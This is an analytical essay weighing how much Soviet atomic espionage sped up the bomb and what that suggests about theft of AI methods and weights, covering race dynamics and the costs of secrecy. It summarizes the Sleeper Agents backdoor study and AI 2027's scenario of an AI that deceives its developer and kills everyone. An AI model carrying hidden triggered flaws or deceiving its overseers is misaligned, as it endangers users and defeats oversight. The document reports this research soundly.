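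Even careful checking could miss a serious error. After Fuchs delivered more material on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, the government ordered the Sarov laboratory to check it by theory and experiment, with the theoretical work due by June 1949. Soviet scientists still pursued Teller's unworkable design for years.

The final check on RDS-1 was a test detonation. Gordin told an audience at the Carnegie Council that the Soviets had no other way to know whether the bomb worked, and that they had only one.

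### Gordin's argument

Gordin's doubt about the time saved depends on four steps:

1. The Soviets had good reason to distrust what the spies sent, and much of it was incomplete.
2. They therefore checked it again and again, and adapted it to their own conditions.
3. This took much of the effort that they would have needed to discover the same things themselves.
4. The spies therefore saved them a great deal of uncertainty, but perhaps no time.

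There is good evidence that the Soviets distrusted the stolen designs and checked them repeatedly. Khariton and Wellerstein confirm both, and Gordin calls the checking an enormous part of the project's work.

The third step is the weak one, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. Khariton's testimony also counts against Gordin here. Khariton says that the Soviets repeated all the American work, but also that the stolen material saved two or three years, so he evidently did not think that the checking had cancelled out the time saved.

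A stolen design also saves the thief from trying designs that don't work. Suppose a team has five plausible designs, only one of which works, and needs six months to try each. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will need three attempts on average, or 18 months. A team that has stolen the working design needs only one attempt. Even if it distrusts the design and spends twice as long checking it, it finishes in 12 months, six months sooner. The theft would save no time if checking tripled the length of the attempt. A rich team could try all five designs at once, in which case the theft would save it money and staff but little time.

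The plutonium gun was a false lead of this kind. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and worked on the gun for more than a year before measurements of spontaneous fission in reactor plutonium ruled it out. Schweber and Wellerstein consider the warning about the gun to be the most valuable information that Fuchs and Hall supplied. Soviet physicists might have predicted the problem, since two of them had discovered spontaneous fission, but they could not have measured it in reactor plutonium until after F-1 started in December 1946. If they had planned on a gun until then, they would have begun serious work on implosion at least a year later than they did.

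Gordin claims less than people sometimes attribute to him. In his reply to Schweber and colleagues, he says he resists counterfactual reasoning, meaning claims about what would have happened otherwise. Any estimate of the time saved, even zero, is such a claim. He did make one when answering a question at the Carnegie Council, saying the Soviets would probably have built the bomb without spy information "in not much longer", which implies a small saving rather than none.

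### Saving uncertainty as well as time

A theft can shorten a project's expected length or make that length easier to predict. Gordin treats these effects as separate in his fourth step, but in a project with several parts, making the length easier to predict can also shorten it.

Suppose a country will have the plutonium for a bomb in four years. Its physicists, working alone, are equally likely to finish a design in two, four or six years, an average of four. With a stolen design, they are certain to finish in four years if they check it slowly, or in three if they check it quickly.

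| How the country gets its design | Design ready | Bomb ready | Average wait for the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | 2, 4 or 6 years | 4, 4 or 6 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Stolen design, slow checking | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Stolen design, quick checking | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years |

If checking is slow, the stolen design takes exactly as long as the country's own research would on average. In Gordin's terms, it saves uncertainty but no time. The country can still expect its bomb eight months sooner, because the stolen design removes the risk that bad luck in its own research would delay the bomb by two years. Good luck would not have brought the bomb forward, because the country would still have had to wait for plutonium.

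Checking the design quickly brings no further gain, because the country has to wait for the plutonium anyway. The Soviet Union was close to this position. Most of the checking took place while other people were mining uranium and building reactors, and the design was ready when the plutonium was. The effort that Gordin describes could therefore have been enormous without delaying the test.

If the plutonium were ready after two years instead, the design would set the date in every case, and a stolen design that was checked slowly would save no time on average. Gordin's conclusion is right for a project held up by design work, but the Soviet project in 1949 was held up by metalwork.

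### What it costs to check an AI method

An AI developer can test many stolen methods in days by comparing a small model trained with the method to one trained without it. It can run dozens of these tests at once, and if one fails, the developer loses some computing time and can try again.

A stolen model is even simpler to test, and unlike RDS-1, it is not destroyed by the test. The thief loads the weights, gives the model problems with known answers, and should know within hours roughly how capable it is.

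However, methods can be hard to reproduce even when their inventors want people to use them. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reported that he tried to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5 percent. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, so few of them resemble today's work on large models. A thief with the code would do better than Raff, and one with only an idea from an overheard conversation would probably do worse.

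A method that works for its inventors can also fail to help others. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or developed in the same codebase that Narang's team used. The researchers suspected that the gains depended heavily on implementation details.

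A failed test is hard for a thief to interpret. The method may be fake, it may be genuine but useless, or the thief may have left out a detail that nobody wrote down. The inventors can ask a colleague what went wrong, but the thief usually can't unless the spy still works with them.

Small tests can also mislead, as Alex Paino of OpenAI pointed out. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues, compared ten architectures and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. But neither Paino nor Tay reports how often promising small results fail in the largest training runs, and the companies that know have little reason to publish their failures.

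A thief can skip the expensive test if he knows that the leader has already used the method in a successful large model. But a research file may describe a plan that the company later dropped, and he can seldom tell from the finished product which of a hundred techniques made it good.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much time a rival could lose to tests and failed runs. In the main example of the computing section, stealing a one-year lead in methods saved a rival about five months. Suppose the rival spends a month on small tests before it can start its next large model, and that there is a one-in-five chance that a stolen method will spoil the large run and set the rival back three months. The average loss is then one month plus about 18 days, so the theft still saves more than three months. The tests would delay the rival less if it ran them while an earlier model was still training.

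Time spent checking would matter more if the stolen lead were shorter. A month of tests uses up a twelfth of a one-year lead but half of a two-month lead. The Soviets could spend years on a design because nobody was about to make it obsolete. An AI developer that spent a few months checking a stolen method might find that it had been published in the meantime, as Tamm's group found with its figures.

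### Decoys and tampering

A company that expects theft could plant false material among its real files. The thief might then waste computing time on a method that does not work, or distrust one that does. Suspecting decoys can have some of this effect even if there are none. The Soviets went to great trouble to look for planted falsehoods, although neither Gordin nor Khariton mentions any that their checks caught.

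Decoys have limits as a defense. A thief can expose a crude one with a small test and lose only a few days. A decoy that looks right to an expert and passes small tests takes skilled people to make, and it may have to include a good deal of true information. It can also fool the company's own researchers unless somebody keeps a list of what is false, and a spy could steal that list. The most effective decoys would probably concern methods that work only at large scale, because the thief can't check those with a small test.

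Tampering with a model is a different problem for the thief, because a model can pass every ordinary test and still contain a hidden change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and someone who did not know the trigger could easily miss it.

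A thief can therefore find out quickly whether a stolen model is capable, but may never be certain that it is safe to rely on. This uncertainty matters little if he wants the model to draft text or answer questions that people can check, but if it writes software for his laboratory, a hidden flaw could damage the next model he builds.

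## From months saved to a lead lost: how far the analogy carries

A stolen AI method that works might bring a rival's next model forward by a few months. People who expect serious consequences from such thefts often cite the Soviet bomb, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Espionage gave the Soviet Union a gain that mattered.
2. The theft of AI methods is similar in the respects that produced this gain.
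3. So the theft of AI methods would matter as much, or more.

Even if both premises are true, the words "or more" require a separate reason to think that a month matters more in AI than it did in the early Cold War. One reason, given in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, is that even a small gain in speed is strategically significant with a truly transformative technology. This is a prediction about AI, and the events of 1949 cannot confirm it.

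### Whether the early bomb helped start the Korean War

A gain of one or two years matters only if something important depended on it, and the most serious candidate is the Korean War. In April 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, and the invasion began on 25 June, ten months after the Soviet test.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the spies made the war more likely even if Gordin is right that they only reduced the Soviets' uncertainty. Without the spies, the Soviets might have had bad luck and tested late, and without a bomb, Stalin might not have approved the invasion. Burr (2009), in his introduction to a set of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, also writes that the bomb "emboldened Stalin" to support the invasion. But Evgueni Bajanov, the historian he quotes, says only that Stalin was more confident of the Communist bloc's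 strength, which had grown in other ways too.

The dates fit the claim. Stalin gave his approval less than eight months after the test, so if the spies saved at least eight months, he would not have had a bomb by then without them. But it is uncertain whether having one changed his mind.

Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev contrast Stalin's approval of a North Korean attack in 1950 with a refusal in 1948. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) instead dates the first request from Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, to March 1949, and quotes the conversation from the Russian archives. Stalin objected that the North's army was not strong enough and that American troops were still in the South. He added that breaking the agreement on the dividing line would give the Americans more reason to intervene. Nothing in the exchange concerned atomic bombs, and the American troops left that June.

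The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 did not settle whether Stalin would support an invasion of South Korea. American RadioWorks reports that he seriously considered a new proposal from Kim Il Sung in the early fall of 1949 but rejected it. Kim (2011), a historian of the Korean War, holds that Stalin opposed an invasion until the end of December, four months after the test. In February 1950 Stalin signed a mutual defense treaty with China.

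The best direct evidence for the claim is what Stalin told Kim Il Sung when he finally agreed to the attack. According to Weathersby, who described the conversation to American RadioWorks, Stalin said that information from the United States showed no mood to intervene, and that the Soviet bomb and the new alliance with China made intervention even less likely. The bomb was one of several reasons he gave, and he kept worrying about the Americans until the day of the attack.

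Historians also dispute whether Stalin wanted to keep the Americans out at all. In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Kim and Stueck disagree about a letter he sent in August 1950 to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia. Stalin wrote with apparent satisfaction that the war was distracting America from Europe and might entangle it with China. Donggil Kim, who also wrote the 2011 article, concludes that Stalin had wanted the Americans to intervene. If Kim is right, Stalin's reason for approving the war can't have been that he thought his bomb would deter them.

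William Stueck thinks Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally after the event. In April Stalin had pressed Kim Il Sung for a quick victory, which makes more sense if he hoped the United States would stay out. Donggil Kim replies that the North was still winning in August, so Stalin had little to excuse. Stueck's reading fits better with what Stalin said before the war. If Stueck is right, the bomb probably made Stalin somewhat more willing to take the risk, though the American withdrawal and the Chinese alliance might have been enough to persuade him without it.

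The early test also had a downside for the Soviet Union. According to Burr, the loss of the American monopoly helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 report that called for massive military spending. The Soviets had kept their test secret to avoid that reaction. Espionage also did some damage unrelated to timing. The exposure of Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chance that countries would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

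Theodore Hall saw the effect of his own spying differently, and suggested in the 1990s that without it the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China. He admitted that this was hypothetical, and so is the claim about Korea. The first premise is plausible, but nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if the Soviet test had come in 1951.

### A fixed target and a moving frontier

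The Soviet Union gained from espionage because it obtained a compact design that worked, had able physicists to use it, and was already building the necessary plants. A strong AI company with plenty of chips is in much the same position when it steals a method. The two cases differ most in what happens after the theft.

Once the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, no American advance could undo that achievement. AI developers, by contrast, release better models every few months, so a rival that matches a model released in spring may be well behind again by autumn.

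In the computing section's main example, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute and year-old methods stays 12 months behind. Stealing all the leader's methods cuts the lag to about seven months.

What happens next depends on where the rival gets its methods. Suppose it does no useful research and normally picks up the leader's methods a year late, from publications, former employees and the leader's products. For a year after the theft, it learns nothing new from these sources because it has already stolen everything they reveal, so its methods don't improve, though its compute keeps growing. The table gives its lag in months.

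| Months since the first theft | No theft | One theft | A theft every six months | Constant access, or research as fast as the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A rival that steals nothing stays 12 months behind the leader. One theft cuts the lag to seven months, but the lag then grows steadily and is back at 12 a year later. If the rival steals repeatedly, the lag grows to nearly ten months between thefts and falls back to about seven after each one. It stays at seven only if the rival has a spy who keeps reporting, or can build on the stolen methods as fast as the leader does.

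Most real rivals fall between the third and last columns, since they do some research of their own. With RDS-2, the Soviet Union ended up close to the last column in bomb design.

The difference between the two technologies is not absolute, though. The American arsenal kept improving after 1949, and Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. They too were trying to catch a rival that kept advancing, but their first test had a special value. AI may have similar thresholds. A model that could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon would be dangerous however much better the leader's newest model was. If a theft brings such a model forward by five months, the leader's later progress doesn't undo that.

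Followers also seem to catch up more easily in AI than they did with the bomb. Gordin notes that in almost 80 years no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, even though every later program knew it could be done. DeepSeek and Moonshot matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months. Knowledge did little to speed up countries that still had to build an industry, whereas AI companies that already have chips can use it immediately. But these companies also get much of it without stealing.

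### Forecasts of what a theft would do

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made some of the boldest claims about AI secrets in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He expected American companies to be years ahead in methods by default, and thought keeping their secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold.

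In the main example, a tenfold gain in effective compute would bring the rival forward by about ten months, and a hundredfold gain by about 20. These figures depend on the leader being far ahead. If methods improve threefold a year, the leader has to be two years ahead before a thief can gain tenfold by copying its methods, and even at tenfold a year it has to be a full year ahead.

The lead looks shorter than that today. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage. If Sacks is right and American methods are also six to nine months ahead, stealing all of them would save China two to four months.

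Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because the secrets leaked. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and he expected reinforcement learning to be part of the next big advance. Chinese companies had reasoning models well within that time. But DeepSeek had published its own work on reinforcement learning before OpenAI announced o1, so independent research is at least as good an explanation as theft.

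His argument about weights is stronger. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Even a thief who had been far behind could use it at once, and in his view any American lead would vanish. In the table, a single theft would move the rival to the last column. The rival would still need chips to run the model, and with a fifth of the leader's compute it could run far fewer copies.

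AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a case of this kind. China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027, and it has enough chips to use them, with about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Later that year the American company finds evidence that its newest AI is deceiving it, but China is only a few months behind, so the company is under pressure to carry on. In one of the two endings the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills everyone.

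*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives the numbers behind the theft. Dean assumed that China would stay about six months behind until it stole the weights. He thought methods would be much harder to protect than the weights. A thief would need only about a kilobyte of text a month, or one long paragraph, to get a useful share of the latest insights, while the weights take up two terabytes. Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but by his own figures it is two billion. About 1,000 employees of the leading company had broad access to its methods, and he expected that number to double by 2026.

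Dean also guessed what share of these people would be spies. He started with 0.5 percent, roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, and let it rise to 1 percent in 2026, which would mean about 20 spies among 2,000 people. The Manhattan Project is a doubtful guide because its spies were mostly communists, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that few governments have ever had an ideology with so many educated followers abroad. According to the essay, AI spies will probably act more often from nationalism or for money. The true rate could be higher or lower than Dean's.

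*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. The scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, and the review now puts that lead at zero to two months. The review covers 2025, so it does not test the prediction of a theft. If everything in the scenario slipped in proportion, the theft would come around the beginning of 2028, but spies could act sooner or later than that.

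Because the lead among American companies is narrow, one of them would gain little by stealing from another. But a foreign service could steal nearly the best methods from any of several companies, so it would need to get into only the least secure.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is more cautious than either forecast. It argues that the value of spying depends on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing techniques will produce transformative AI if developers make their models large enough. If that hypothesis is true, there may be no algorithmic counterpart to the implosion design, and stealing abstract ideas would not help much. The formula in the computing section gives the same result, because a theft saves less time when methods contribute a smaller share of progress.

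The essay adds that spies could still pass on useful engineering knowledge, such as how to process data or assemble the necessary computing power. It quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, a prominent supporter of the hypothesis, who warns against underestimating "the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". A recipe for training at scale may therefore be the more likely target.

### How much one case can support

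Writers on AI chose a famous case in the Soviet bomb, and it is famous because the theft succeeded and the weapon was the most powerful of its time. Thefts that led nowhere are harder to remember. The less famous cases have mixed results. Pakistan seems to have gained little from Chinese blueprints, and East German industry gained mainly where it was already strong. Anyone who started from those cases would expect less from the theft of AI methods.

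American forecasters in the 1940s also had an easier question than AI forecasters do. Gordin points out that they were worried about one adversary and one technology, and already knew how the technology worked. Nearly all of them still expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Nobody knows what AGI will require, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret, as governments did then.

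AI methods have spread without any proven theft, which is another reason to doubt the third step of the argument. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release open-weight models with strong abilities in coding, reasoning and other tasks. When knowledge spreads this fast, stealing it mostly lets the thief learn sooner what it would have learned anyway.

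But if the American accusations of distillation are even partly true, some of these developers caught up by copying, and their success is evidence that taking a competitor's knowledge works. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company copied or did its own research, because both approaches can produce equally good models.

### Whether a smaller lead raises the risk

Some of these writers worry more about an AI that nobody can control than about which country wins. They reason that a developer with a large lead has time to work on safety. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. He suggests, for example, using the margin for six extra months of research on making sure that a very capable AI does what its developers intend.

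Suppose this research does take six months, and the leader makes no other progress in the meantime. A leader 12 months ahead could lose five months to a theft, do the research and still be a month in front. A leader four months ahead would fall behind during the research even without a theft. The theft changes the outcome for a leader eight months ahead, which could have done the research and stayed in front before the theft but would fall behind if it tried afterwards. On Sacks's estimate, the United States is not far from this last position, although nobody knows how long the safety research would take.

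*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarizes two game-theoretic models of such races. In "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman find that the risk is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects, and are close together in the race. Espionage tends to bring about all three conditions.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex model. They agree that hostility always makes a race more dangerous, but find that a close race can be safer than a very uneven one. A developer far behind a hostile leader may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it can hope to win without taking that gamble. So a theft that narrows the gap could sometimes reduce the risk. The essay's author thinks the added hostility would outweigh this benefit. That seems likely if the victim discovers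 the theft, but a theft that stays secret narrows the gap without adding hostility.

A reader of the essay objected that a leader can relax only if it knows it is ahead. Without good information about its rival, it might assume the two are level and do as little safety work as possible. A country that believed it was losing might also turn to sabotage or war, which these models leave out.

The American experience in 1949 fits the objection only in part. Poor information made the Americans too relaxed at first and then too alarmed. Burr reports that three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Three days later, Truman announced that the test had taken place. Within another two weeks, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States, long before they had weapons to deliver.

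### The costs of secrecy

Better secrecy is the obvious defense against theft, and it has sometimes worked. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner recounts how Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi in 1940 to withhold his finding that graphite was suitable for a reactor. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly. The Germans had no American figure to check his against, so they chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed their bomb program. That is a lot to attribute to one measurement, but the story illustrates that secrecy is most valuable when it keeps a rival from discovering its own mistake.

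The Manhattan Project kept out Axis spies and hid its work from Congress and the public but failed to stop spying by its Soviet ally, according to Alex Wellerstein, whose history of nuclear secrecy is a source for *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. General Groves later argued that his security system had been meant to prevent leaks and indiscretions rather than to find disloyal people. AI companies could likewise end up with regulators and the public knowing little about their best models while foreign spies know a good deal.

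Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner answers that the United States is better off with 90 percent of its speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen. This comparison assumes that strict security works and lax security fails, but neither is certain. In the main example, slowing the leader's work on methods by a tenth would shorten its lead by about half a month each year, while the theft of a one-year lead in methods would shorten it by about five months. The slowdown is worth accepting if the added security cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by at least ten percentage points. If the gap would soon reopen after a theft, security has to reduce the risk by more than that.

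Losing half a month a year matters little to a country but a lot to a company that is at most two months ahead of its competitors. If only one company tightened its security, it could fall behind competitors that didn't. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem, which is a reason for governments to set the same requirements for every company.

Strict security would also hurt recruitment. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and notes that government background checks can take months or years. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, says in the article that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with the weights of frontier models. Limiting the rules this way is less helpful for protecting research methods, which RAND considers harder than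 weights to keep in one secure place.

Suspicion can also drive talented people to the other side. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

Secrecy can hide dangers along with methods. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that if few people can examine an AI, it may be harder to recognize that it has goals its developers did not intend. It cites the early Cold War, when the United States built up a large arsenal of hydrogen bombs without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using them. *AI 2027* predicts that secrecy will leave decisions about the most capable systems to a few executives and officials, with little oversight. Companies could publish their safety findings and keep their training methods secret, but it may be hard to explain why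 a model deceives people without revealing how they trained it.

Wellerstein's main warning to other fields about secrecy is that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". He adds that they may not even stop the technology from spreading. He would consider secrecy for information that others are unlikely to discover for themselves, that could do much more harm than good, and that someone can effectively control. Most AI methods seem to fail the first test, because competitors have repeatedly worked them out within months. A technique that made models much better at designing pathogens would be a stronger candidate, and a company could guard it closely without closing off the rest of its research.
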